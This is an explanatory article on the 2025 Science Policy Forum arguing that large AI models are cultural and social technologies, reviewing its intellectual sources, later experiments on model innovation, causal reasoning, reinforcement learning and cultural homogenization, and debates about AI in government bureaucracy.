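# "Large AI models are cultural and social technologies": the 2025 Science article by Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans

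## The ideas behind the article, up to early 2025

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) is a four-page article in *Science* by Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans. They class large AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. They reject the more common view that these programs are becoming intelligent agents. *Science* published the article online on 13 March 2025, after anonymous peer review, as a Policy Forum, a format for argument about science and public affairs. The article combines two older lines of thought, one from the psychology of children and one from the study of markets and states, and presents no new experiment.

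The authors come from four disciplines. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, had called language models "cultural technologies" since at least 2022 and had compared their abilities with children's. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, had argued that fears about AI are an aftershock of the Industrial Revolution. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, studies the relationship between AI and innovation. Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, had written with Shalizi about AI's similarity to markets and bureaucracies. Farrell (2025) describes the article as combining these ideas in a newsletter post of the same title announcing its publication.

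### Models, agents and AGI

Developers train a language model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. The model repeatedly predicts the next word in a passage, and each error leads to a small adjustment of the numbers inside the model. After training, those numbers hold a statistical summary of which words tend to follow which, and the model can produce new text by predicting one word after another.

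A later stage, reinforcement learning, turns this raw predictor into an assistant. In the version that was standard in 2023, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they liked more probable. Farrell and colleagues put the number of such raters in the tens of thousands. In another version, a program replaces the raters and checks whether the model got a math problem right or wrote code that runs, and training rewards success. Rewards of this second kind have since become a large part of training, which makes the experiments below harder to interpret.

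For Farrell and colleagues, an agent perceives a changing world and acts on it, builds models of that world, revises them as evidence comes in, and sets itself new goals, as people and other animals do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that would match or exceed people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Much of the public argument about AI assumes that language models are on the way to becoming AGI agents.

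### Gopnik: transmission without discovery

Gopnik objected to that assumption in a *Wall Street Journal* essay in July 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. She wrote of language models that "intelligence and agency are the wrong categories for understanding them" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). She thought they should be compared to libraries and search engines, which pass on what people already know.

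In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (online October 2023, in print 2024), Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik made this idea testable. They distinguish two kinds of mental process. People use the first kind, which includes perception, causal reasoning and theory-building, to seek the truth. They infer the structure of the world from the data it produces, and new evidence can overturn their conclusions. The second kind passes on a belief or skill faithfully, whether or not it fits the world. The two can conflict even in people. For example, children who watch an adult perform a long sequence of actions will often copy every step, including those that plainly contribute nothing to the result.

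A culture needs both imitation and discovery, since imitation would be useless if nobody ever found anything out. Yiu and colleagues argue that language models only transmit existing knowledge, because nothing in their training was designed to make them seek the truth. They even object to calling a model's false statements "hallucinations", because the word implies that the model can tell true from false. They grant that transmission can yield some novelty. For example, anyone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder reaches a higher one. But they doubt that models can make the larger leap to a solution unlike anything already recorded.

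Their first experiment had two tasks involving tools. In the innovation task, participants had to achieve a goal without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass. They chose among three objects: one associated with the missing tool but useless for the job (a ruler), one that looked unrelated but would work (a round-bottomed teapot), and one that was irrelevant (a stove). In the imitation task, they saw the same objects and said which went best with the compass. The expected answer was the ruler. The researchers tested 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. Each model answered every question six times, once for each possible order of the options, because the order could change its answer.

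| | Imitation (% expected answer) | Innovation (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Children, 3–7 | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

Every model did worse on innovation than on imitation, as the hypothesis predicted. The oldest of the three OpenAI models, text-davinci-003, scored 9% on innovation, far below the 33% expected from guessing, so something was steering it away from the useful object. The newest scored 76%. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik's May 2023 preprint, *Imitation versus Innovation*, had not included GPT-4 and described the models as "much less capable" than people at innovation, but the word "much" was gone by October.

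The second experiment used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music when the right blocks are on it. "Blicket" is a nonsense word for a block that works the machine, chosen so that nobody can answer from general knowledge. Some machines need any one blicket (a disjunctive rule), while others need two together (a conjunctive rule). A learner who knows which kind of rule applies can find the blickets much faster. Yiu and colleagues report that four-year-olds worked out the machines by playing with them, while the language models, which received the results as text, "did not produce the correct causal overhypotheses", meaning the general rules.

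The underlying data are more mixed. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. When warm-up examples had shown both rules in action, the models named the right rule in five of six tests, though the prompt had spelled out the rules in two of those five. But they had trouble identifying the right blocks. In one test, GPT-3 named the single correct blicket along with six wrong ones. When the warm-up left the rules open, only one answer in six picked out exactly the right blocks. LaMDA, another Google model, fits the summary better. In *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), it scored between 0.44 and 1.12 on four versions of the blicket task, compared with 3.42 on an easy question about gears.

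The comparison with children was also uneven, in both directions. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), 85 children had to gather their own evidence, taking a little over twelve actions on average, whereas the models were given a full set of results. But the researchers asked only the models which rule the machine followed, because small children rarely give a meaningful answer to such a question.

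### Newer models on the same tests

All of these models are long out of date, and later ones have done much better. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) wrote twenty new tool problems to rule out memorized answers, and added a second tempting but useless object to each. When told to assess each option before choosing, GPT-4o got 86.0% right, compared with 88.2% for British adults, which was not a statistically significant difference. It chose a wig as a substitute for a broom, which GPT-3.5 never did. It failed a problem that most people solved, cutting a cucumber into cubes with a ruler, perhaps because people learn that this works by handling rulers and cucumbers. With nine objects to choose from, people scored eight points higher than GPT-4o, but in that test it wasn't told to assess each option first.

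Gjerde and colleagues also note that in the original scores, GPT-4 trailed the children by 9.3 points and the children trailed the adults by 10.5. Nobody took the larger gap to mean that children cannot innovate.

Models look less capable on a harder test, *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), which asks them to name both the useful object and the part of it that makes it useful. GPT-5.2 chose the right object 52% of the time and the right object and part 18% of the time. These figures can't be compared directly with the children's, since the task is different and much finer-grained, and GPT-5.2 itself generated the problems and the correct answers. Still, they suggest that picking a plausible object from a short list is the easy part of tool innovation.

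The change is larger on blicket tasks. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models lean toward disjunctive rules. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), the models reliably inferred these rules but failed on conjunctive ones, an error that adults tend to make and young children do not. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), including Gopnik, let adults and six models run their own tests on a machine with four objects, two of which mattered. A fully correct answer named both those objects and the rule. GPT-5 gave one in 22 of 24 conjunctive trials and all 24 disjunctive trials, while adults did so in 34 of 51 and 48 of 51, respectively.

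The other five models did worse than the adults on conjunctive rules, and DeepSeek's basic chat model solved one trial in 24. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models are less accurate and less efficient than the top human performers. The accuracy comparison means little, because they defined the top performers as people who had got everything right. The efficiency comparison is more informative. In their successful conjunctive trials, those six people needed 8.5 tests on average, while GPT-5 needed 10.4 and successful adults as a whole needed 11.2.

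The 2023 blicket result no longer holds for the best language models. But the deeper question for Yiu and colleagues was what a system can learn from text and images alone, and GPT-5 is a poor test of that because its training went well beyond predicting text. It may even have been trained on blicket problems, which are included in *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of puzzles with checkable answers for reinforcement learning. Yiu and colleagues had already found some models citing the published blicket papers in their replies. In the 2026 experiment, GPT-5 also chose a test, saw the outcome and chose again. This is a very simple version of the contact with the world that Gopnik thought these systems lacked, and it seems to have been enough for a very simple problem. Real discovery requires more, and *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) describes AI agents that repair simulated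 biological networks but can't explain the fault.

### Simon, Hayek and Scott

The article's other source is a social science tradition that treats institutions as devices for processing information, and it does not depend on test scores.

Herbert Simon, who worked on both organizations and early AI, described markets and bureaucracies as artificial (human-made) systems that handle problems too complex for any one person. In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell (2025) summarizes Simon's view that individuals have a very limited ability to solve problems and so hand much of the work to larger social systems. A tax office, for example, uses forms, rules and a division of labor to process millions of returns, though no official in it could grasp them all.

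The economist Friedrich Hayek, writing in 1945, saw prices as the main device for sharing knowledge about an economy. That knowledge is scattered among millions of people, much of it never written down, and prices condense it into numbers that others can act on. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, gives the example of a company that makes car batteries, which needs to know what lithium costs but not how to mine it.

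James Scott, an anthropologist and political scientist, studied how states carry out the same process, and was more critical of it. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998) he argued that officials replace rich local knowledge with simple categories that make a population "legible", so that they can count, tax and govern it. Permanent surnames are one of his examples. Scott accepted that large democracies need such simplification, but he also described the disasters that followed when rulers forced the world to match their categories.

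Farrell and colleagues call prices and official categories lossy representations, meaning summaries that leave out information that nobody can recover from them. Shalizi and Farrell made the connection to AI. In 2012, Shalizi responded to predictions of a coming "Singularity", in which machines outgrow human control, by arguing that it had already happened. The Industrial Revolution, he argued, had brought vast impersonal systems that no individual understood or directed. In June 2023, he and Farrell applied this argument to language models in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an essay for *The Economist*. A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, a slave that rebels against its makers, and it had become a popular internet joke about what lies behind a chatbot's friendly manner. Farrell and Shalizi accepted the comparison, but argued that the market and the state are shoggoths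 too, and that people have lived among them for two centuries.

In his longer version of the essay, Farrell discusses the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry compressed image of the web. He agrees with it, but replies that prices, bureaucratic categories and opinion polls are just as blurry, perhaps more so, and societies rely on them anyway. The useful questions are then how the new system will compete or combine with the old ones. For example, could a model carry more of Hayek's scattered knowledge than a price does? If an official lets a model summarize a case, can anyone trace the decision afterwards, as one can at least in principle follow a paper trail? Farrell later wrote two more *Economist* essays on AI before 2025, one comparing the field's internal quarrel to a religious schism and one, with the sociologist Marion Fourcade, on what language models will do to human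 rituals.

The 2023 writing contains less argument about agency. Farrell states that neither models nor markets are intelligent or able to make choices on their own behalf, but he supports the claim about models only by likening them to markets. He also relies here on Gopnik, who had commented on a draft of the essay. Shalizi (2023), in *On Shoggothim*, a note on his own website, credits her with the view that a language model has more in common with a library catalog than with a mind. In the same note, he describes a difference that the comparison with markets can obscure. Markets, corporations and states "actually run on human beings", whereas a language model takes in what human beings have produced. A trained model can therefore keep answering even if people stop writing, while a market stops when people stop trading.

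## The argument of March 2025: what large models are

Farrell and colleagues bring these two traditions together in an argument about what kind of thing a large model is. It has five steps:

1. People rely on cultural technologies to learn from one another and on social technologies to coordinate. Social technologies work through lossy summaries, such as a price or an election result, which are useful but can hide dangers. Central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis of 2008 was building.
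2. These technologies depend on people, who are agents. Their discoveries and goals supply what the technologies pass on.
3. Large models summarize a vast body of human-made text and images, much as a library catalog or search engine does. They also reorganize it, as markets and bureaucracies do with their own material. A user can have a simple argument rewritten in flowery metaphors, or ornate prose reduced to plain language. Large models therefore belong to the same family.
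4. Large models lack the capacities that make people agents, and scaling (using the same designs with more data and computing power) will not supply them.
5. Large models look like agents because people find large, complex systems hard to think about and so personify them. Storytellers have always used invented characters to pass on information, and it is easy to treat a market or a state as if it had a mind. Chatbots are "the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit".

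Farrell and colleagues state their conclusion in a weaker and a stronger form. They write that people should not view large models "primarily" as intelligent agents, which leaves room for some degree of agency, but they also call the models "fundamentally different" from agents. Both statements concern the large models of 2025 and the near future, and neither rules out artificial agents altogether. They mention that some systems in robotics try to find things out for themselves, and they see no reason in principle why a machine could not succeed, since human brains do.

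The authors also separate what models are from how large their effects will be. Classifying models as a cultural technology does not, on its own, predict the size of those effects. Steam and electricity greatly affected culture without being cultural technologies, and Wikipedia is a cultural technology whose effects may be limited. The authors do think that being a cultural and social technology raises the models' potential impact, because print, markets and bureaucracies helped to transform society in the 18th and 19th centuries. But those are the most successful examples of a category that also includes card catalogs.

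### How a model summarizes text

A month after the article appeared, Shalizi (2025) explained the statistics behind it in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*. A language model estimates a probability distribution over sequences of text, meaning how likely each sequence is. A prompt conditions that distribution by narrowing it to text that would plausibly follow the prompt, and the model's answer is a random sample from what remains. In Shalizi's view, a prompt that tells the model to "be an agent" only makes it produce the kind of text that follows a description of an agent.

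Counting alone could not produce such a distribution, because almost every long prompt is new and nothing in the training text follows those exact words. The model needs smoothing, which means borrowing information from similar contexts. Shalizi's online notebook page *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), which he still updates, gives a simplified version of the procedure:

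- Look back over the recent text.
- Find passages in the training data that resemble it.
- Average over the words that came next in those passages.
- Pick a word at random according to the resulting probabilities, add it to the text, and start again.

A real model can't look anything up, because it doesn't keep its training text, only the numbers it learned from it. There are typically billions of these numbers, and they determine which contexts count as alike. A component called "attention" does part of the smoothing. For each word in the prompt, it takes a weighted average over that word and the earlier ones, giving more weight to those it scores as more similar.

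Shalizi doesn't think the argument depends on these details. Any method that learned the distribution of text well enough would do, and he would like to see someone try a giant version of Lempel-Ziv, the compression method behind the gzip program. He expects it might work less well but thinks its failures would be instructive. He makes the same point jokingly in his title, which likens the fear that language models will grow into an uncontrollable superintelligence to having nightmares about card catalogs running wild.

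The comparison with a catalog has limits, and Shalizi's notebook mentions some of them. A catalog points to existing documents, whereas a model generates new text. He also grants that predicting the next word correctly is a very powerful goal, because the best possible predictor would reveal a lot about the process that produced the text. A system trained to predict text could therefore contain more than facts about text. To predict the moves in records of chess games perfectly, for example, a program would have to keep track of the board. Shalizi calls it a "fascinating and important question" whether current models do anything like this. The answer matters for the fourth step, because building models of the world is part of the authors' definition of an agent.

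### What the summary loses

Smoothing is also one reason why the models are lossy, since treating two contexts as alike means ignoring the difference between them. An invented example shows the cost. Suppose that a stock phrase is the right continuation with probability 0.9 in 990 contexts and with probability 0.1 in ten others. A model that lumps all 1,000 together arrives at a single estimate:

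(990 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.892

This is off by only 0.008 in the common contexts but by 0.792 in the rare ones. Nobody can infer the ten exceptions from 0.892, because 1,000 identical contexts would give the same figure.

Lumping the contexts together is still sensible if data are scarce. Suppose each context appears just once in the training data. Separate estimates would each be 1 or 0, depending on whether the phrase happened to appear, and would be off by 0.18 on average. The pooled estimate has an average error of about 0.02, although in the ten rare contexts its error is more than four times that of the separate estimates.

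More data and a larger model can help, because the model may learn to tell the ten contexts apart. But some contexts will always be rarer than others, and some will be new. Farrell and colleagues conclude that large models tend to be most accurate in the situations most common in their training data, which is why they worry about cultural homogenization. In *AI as Social Technology*, a May 2026 Knight Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi add that a model's output may not show that a context is unfamiliar. In the example, the output would sound just as confident in the ten contexts where the phrase is usually wrong.

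### The people behind a cover letter

According to Farrell and colleagues, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in a "technically mediated relationship" with thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's answers. All these people helped shape the probabilities from which the new letter is sampled. Shalizi adds people who wrote job-hunting handbooks. In his programming example, a model that writes a search pattern for cleaning up data connects the user with people who once answered questions on the website Stack Overflow. Anyone with access to the model and its training data can partly trace these connections with influence functions, a statistical method that estimates how much each document contributed to an output.

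The example explains why the authors call models social as well as cultural. It draws attention back to the people who supplied the material and to the question of what they are owed. It is a persuasive account of where a model's abilities come from.

It is much weaker as evidence that models aren't agents. A human ghostwriter who had read thousands of cover letters would also connect a client with the people who wrote them, and nobody would doubt that the ghostwriter was an agent. Farrell comes close to this point in the newsletter post announcing the article, where he remarks that if large models are a mediated relationship with many other people's knowledge, then so is the article. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) still classes AI as a cultural and social technology and not a humanlike mind, but it also calls the model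 "a new actor" that is rewriting culture.

The claim that models lack agency therefore needs separate support. Farrell and colleagues cite the work comparing children with language models, and they also point to hallucinations. They consider these endemic because models "have no conception of truth and falsity" and simply generate samples. Sampling explains why a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one, but errors alone can't show that models lack the concept of truth, since people who have it also say false things with confidence. Shalizi is blunter than the joint article, writing that the models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, do not reason or plan, and don't even have goals in the way a thermostat does.

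### What separates print from steam

Print and steam both changed the world, but Farrell and his coauthors count only print as a cultural and social technology. A reader who commented on Farrell's newsletter post objected that the article likens large models to some past technologies without explaining why a steam engine doesn't qualify. Perhaps all technologies are cultural and social to different degrees.

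Shalizi counts a technology as specifically cultural if it changes how people pass things on, as writing, printing and sound recording do. Every technology is cultural in a loose sense, because people pass on the knowledge of how to make and use it, but a steam engine that pumps water out of a mine does not change how they pass things on. Language models meet the criterion because they give people a new way to retrieve what others have written.

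This settles the clear cases but helps less with steam-powered printing presses, or with railways that carried newspapers, which also changed how ideas spread. Shalizi could reply that the press spreads the ideas and the engine only drives it, but then the label applies to particular uses of a technology. The reader's continuum still holds, though a chatbot would sit near the same end of it as print.

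The social part is harder to defend, because the authors define it in different ways. In 2025 Farrell and colleagues followed Simon, who saw markets and bureaucracies as processing information so that people can coordinate on a large scale. Steam engines clearly don't fit that definition. The Knight Institute essay defines a social technology more broadly, as "a systematic means of reorganizing social relationships among human beings". Steam-powered factories reorganized the relationship between workers and employers, so the steam engine might now qualify, depending on what "systematic means" excludes. In another newsletter post, *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell comes even closer to the reader's position, describing mechanization, electrification, computers and AI as stages of one long transformation in which technical and social change are inseparable.

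Simon's narrower definition separates the cases better, but it raises the question of how much coordination language models provide. Prices let lithium mines and battery makers adjust to each other without talking, whereas two applicants who get their cover letters from the same chatbot don't adjust to each other. Feedback is also slow. The Knight Institute essay notes that the leading models are so expensive to train that developers update them only at long intervals. In this respect a language model is more like a reference book than a market. It could still coordinate people indirectly if enough of them followed its advice or if organizations used it to direct their work.

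### After reinforcement learning

The article describes large models as designed to reproduce the actual probabilities of text, images and video. That is true of the first stage of training but not of reinforcement learning, as Shalizi recognizes in a footnote. He writes that developers can deliberately teach a model a different distribution from that of its training text, and that training on human ratings does this to some extent. He thinks the possibilities are huge, and gives the example of a hobbyist's image generator that makes pictures of a fantasy world and was trained almost entirely on the output of its own earlier versions.

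Shalizi calls this "tilting" the distribution, and the term is mathematically accurate for a common form of reinforcement learning. As Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, the goal is to maximize reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(*r*/*c*), where *r* is the reward for that answer and *c* sets the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

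Suppose a model gets a problem right 4% of the time, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and *c* is 0.2. The probability of a right answer is multiplied by about 148 and, after rescaling, becomes 86%. The model could already produce all of these answers, but 86% is no longer an estimate of what people tend to write. The penalty is optional, and without it the shift can be more extreme. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) warns that training for reward can put much of a model's probability on single outputs. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) treats imitating human demonstrations and maximizing correctness as separate goals and proposes a way to pursue both.

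Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training adds new abilities or only brings out old ones. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training with automatically checked answers. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the originals overtook them when both had many. On one set of math problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' lines of reasoning were already present in the originals. This supports the *Science* article's view because it suggests that reinforcement learning mostly selects from what a model absorbed from human text.

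Clay and colleagues argue that the limit comes from the reward. They trained a model on a single competition problem that it initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only correct final answers raised this to only 10.2%, because the model had few successes to learn from. Partial credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%, and some of the solutions combined those steps differently from the reference solution. But the researchers took the steps from a known solution, so human knowledge still guided the search. When they first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, neither kind of reward raised its success rate above zero.

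Reinforcement learning can have a large effect even when it changes few words. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a small model whose score on hard math problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with this training. They let the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' top choices for the next word or word fragment differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Merely making the original model favor the answers it already found more likely brought no consistent gain on these problems, so the training had taught it something about which choices to make. The training also made the model's answers more uniform. Sixteen answers to a problem had about three different openings on average, compared with nearly sixteen for the original model.

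All these experiments used fairly small models with openly available weights, so they may understate what the largest developers achieve. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that more reinforcement learning lets models perform tasks they previously couldn't do, however much computing they used when answering. This wouldn't strictly contradict the article's claim about scaling, which concerns larger versions of the same designs. But that claim is a poor guide to what developers can get from large models, because they have also changed how they train them.

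"Summary of human culture" is still a good description of where a model's material comes from, but after reinforcement learning it no longer explains which answer the model gives. The article's explanation of hallucinations needs the most revision. When a program checks a calculation or runs code, the reward depends on whether the answer works, even if nobody has written anything like it. Training in those fields now favors truth, whereas Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik said in 2023 that nothing in training was designed to do so. It doesn't necessarily favor honesty about uncertainty. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* points out that a reward that counts only right answers encourages a model to guess when it is unsure.

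## Policy implications, from the 2025 article to the 2026 essay on bureaucracy

If large models are social technologies like print, markets and bureaucracies, the history of those technologies should suggest what problems to expect. Farrell and colleagues use that history to ask who will gain and lose, whether culture will become more uniform or more fragmented, and what new institutions could limit the damage. They propose no specific law, regulator or standard.

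### Who gains, who loses, and what could help

Cultural technologies create a conflict between the people who produce information and the businesses that distribute it. Writers and publishers need each other, but publishers profit when text is cheap and writers profit when distribution is cheap. Digital distribution had already sharpened this conflict, as the troubles of local newspapers and academic journals show. Farrell and colleagues think large models could make it worse, because a few companies own the systems that process all the available information at once, and may be able to keep most of the gains. They also mention the worry that models will displace knowledge workers, as earlier technologies displaced typists and people who did calculations by hand.

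Large models could also shift political power. Policymakers tend to concentrate on what they can measure, and the models will make some kinds of knowledge easier to see while drawing attention away from the rest. The authors expect AI experts and policymakers to gain influence, and the people who supply the data or have AI used on them to lose it.

Societies eventually built institutions to temper the effects of earlier technologies. Editors, peer review and libel law did this for print, and deposit insurance protected savers from bank failures. These institutions worked unevenly, needed constant revision, and came about only because people fought for them. Market prices also often don't reflect the harm from carbon emissions, and a carbon tax can help correct this, but only if a government imposes it.

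Farrell and colleagues don't identify the equivalent of a carbon tax for large models. They take no position on whether AI companies should pay the writers whose work they train on, or who should be liable when a chatbot defames someone. They also leave out deliberate misuse such as cyberattacks. They are only a little more definite about what researchers should do. They want computer scientists and social scientists to study these effects together, and engineers to consider who benefits from a system while designing it.

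### Superintelligence as a distraction

Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans think talk of superintelligent agents distracts from these issues. They criticize both the "boomers", who promise a near-future paradise, and the "doomers", who fear a machine takeover. Past struggles over technology were between groups of people, though commentators in the technology industry often describe the future as a contest between humans and machines.

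That last point holds whether or not large models are agents, since even an autonomous system would have owners, users and people whose jobs it took. The charge of distraction is harder to support. Farrell and colleagues offer no evidence that concern about one kind of risk reduces concern about the other, and a government could work on both. The charge also depends on their view of agency, because if current models can act as agents, controlling them is already a problem.

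### Is culture becoming more uniform?

Homogenization is the easiest of the article's concerns to test. Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans expect it because large models handle common situations best, and they compare it with the sociologist Max Weber's fear that markets and bureaucracies would make life uniform. But they also cite John Stuart Mill, who hoped that trade would expose people to other ways of living, and say only that large models "might" prove Weber right.

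The reasoning has a gap, because a model that reproduced the distribution of human text perfectly would give answers as varied as people's. Homogenization must therefore come from errors that favor the common over the rare, or from later training, which can make a model's answers much more alike.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how varied models' answers are. They gave 100 open-ended requests, based on real messages to chatbots, to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity between pairs of answers, with identical answers scoring 1. For the 25 models they report in detail, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82,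 compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers.

Jiang and colleagues' result for different models matters because Farrell and colleagues suggest using many models to protect diversity. They imagine "society-like" groups of models that encode different perspectives, debate one another and produce hybrid ideas. Combining the leading companies' chatbots may add little variety if they already give similar answers. But Farrell and colleagues have in mind models that differ by design, which Jiang and colleagues did not test.

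The scores may also exaggerate the problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. Pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, the bottom of the range for different models. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, but the original study's same-request pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

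Schaeffer and colleagues also reexamined the study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In a set of their answers from 43 models, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving, so the two groups were a poor description of the answers, which still varied little. However, time was one of the least varied of twelve topics, and changing the prompt reliably produced more diverse answers. The river metaphor was already a cliché long before chatbots, and neither team asked people for metaphors, so it is unclear whether 90% is unusually high.

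*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) does include a human comparison. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 students wrote essays on self-driving cars and revised them after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students had made fairly small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, toward a kind of essay no student had written. This happened even when the instructions allowed only minimal edits. One supposed grammar correction reversed a student's claim, from the perks of self-driving cars not outweighing the cons to the drawbacks not outweighing the benefits.

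This is the better evidence for homogenization, though it covers only one topic and fairly small models. Part of the evidence is a two-dimensional map of the essays, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that such maps captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in their own data.

In a separate trial, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and randomly selected 55 of them to have access to GPT-4o mini. Extensive use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. But participants chose how much to use it, and people without strong opinions may have been more willing to let it write their essays.

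*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) says earlier experiments give "partial support" for homogenization. In one, by Doshi and Hauser, people who saw a model's ideas wrote better stories, but the stories were more alike. Science may have a similar problem. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research by Hao and others in which scientists who used AI had three to five times the output and citations, while science as a whole covered a narrower range of topics. If so, lost variety resembles carbon pollution, in that each user benefits and has little reason to consider the harm to everyone else. Better design might reduce that harm. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), a mathematical study of writers who share an assistant, identifies conditions in which personalized assistants would preserve differences between writers.

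Large models are also affecting the institutions that are supposed to temper new technologies. According to an analysis that Abdulhai and colleagues cite, AI wrote or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews for a leading machine learning conference in 2026. Those reviews put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research, and their scores were one point higher on average.

### Coarse-grainings and power

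Farrell and Shalizi discuss government in *AI as Social Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a lossy representation, such as a price or a census category, a "coarse-graining". Macaques have one too, a rough ranking that builds up as each animal signals submission to those likely to beat it in a fight. With this ranking, they don't need to remember every past encounter.

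Farrell and Shalizi ask what information any coarse-graining discards and who benefits from the omission. Their main example comes from William Cronon's history of Chicago, *Nature's Metropolis* (1991). In the 19th century, a national grain market needed standard grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting every load. But the grades also gave an advantage to the owners of grain elevators, who could mix the grain they bought from farmers before selling it.

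Suppose, for example, that the top grade allows up to 2% dirt. One farmer's wheat contains 1% and earns the top price, while another's contains 3% and earns less. The elevator owner mixes equal amounts of the two, gets wheat with 2% dirt, and sells all of it as top grade. The owner profits from a difference in quality that the grades conceal. Many farmers felt cheated, but they found it hard to organize against a system that looked technical and was difficult to explain.

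People may find a large model even harder to challenge than a grade, because a grade has a definition they can dispute, while some of the categories inside a model may not match any human concept.

### The case for AI officials

Some writers hope AI will free government from these old problems. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) consider what an AGI as capable as the top tenth of skilled adults could do for public administration. Like Farrell and Shalizi, they draw on Simon's account of the limits of individual minds, but they think an AGI could remove many of them.

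They describe two possible designs. In one, a single vast system does all of an agency's work and runs copies of itself in parallel. In the other, the agency keeps its traditional offices and rules, but AI agents fill the posts. They expect either design to make decisions faster and more consistent, and hope it will also make them fairer.

Tax audits are Bullock and colleagues' most persuasive example. The US tax agency audits many people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, partly because their returns are simple enough for a rule-based program to process. Black single mothers bear a disproportionate share of these audits. Bullock and colleagues think a more capable system could take account of people's circumstances and stop auditing them over minor discrepancies. It could also handle the complicated returns of the rich.

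They recommend combining AI with human judgment and oversight, rather than handing over government without safeguards. They fear that AGI could produce either an oppressive state or one too weak to govern, and they particularly warn that a centralized system would leave decisions to very few people. They also doubt that current methods can make AI officials transparent enough.

### What greater capability would not solve

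Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge these warnings but argue that no plausible AGI descended from current technology could replace bureaucracy. One reason is that public agencies pursue goals with no common scale. During the Depression, the US Work Projects Administration had to balance stimulating the economy against immediate help for the unemployed. A program can maximize

*wA* + (1 − *w*)*B*

where *A* and *B* measure progress toward two goals and *w* is the weight given to the first. But the calculation can't say what *w* should be. That choice is political, and officials at every level keep making and revising such choices as they adjust to one another. Carrying out orders from the top is only part of their work.

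This argument is the most durable of their objections because it doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes, but it doesn't fully support their conclusion. Human officials have no objective value of *w* either, and an AGI of the kind Bullock and colleagues describe could presumably weigh competing goals as well as most people do, though it would still lack the authority to decide for others. Since Bullock and his coauthors also want humans to remain accountable, the two sides are closer on this point than they appear in the essay.

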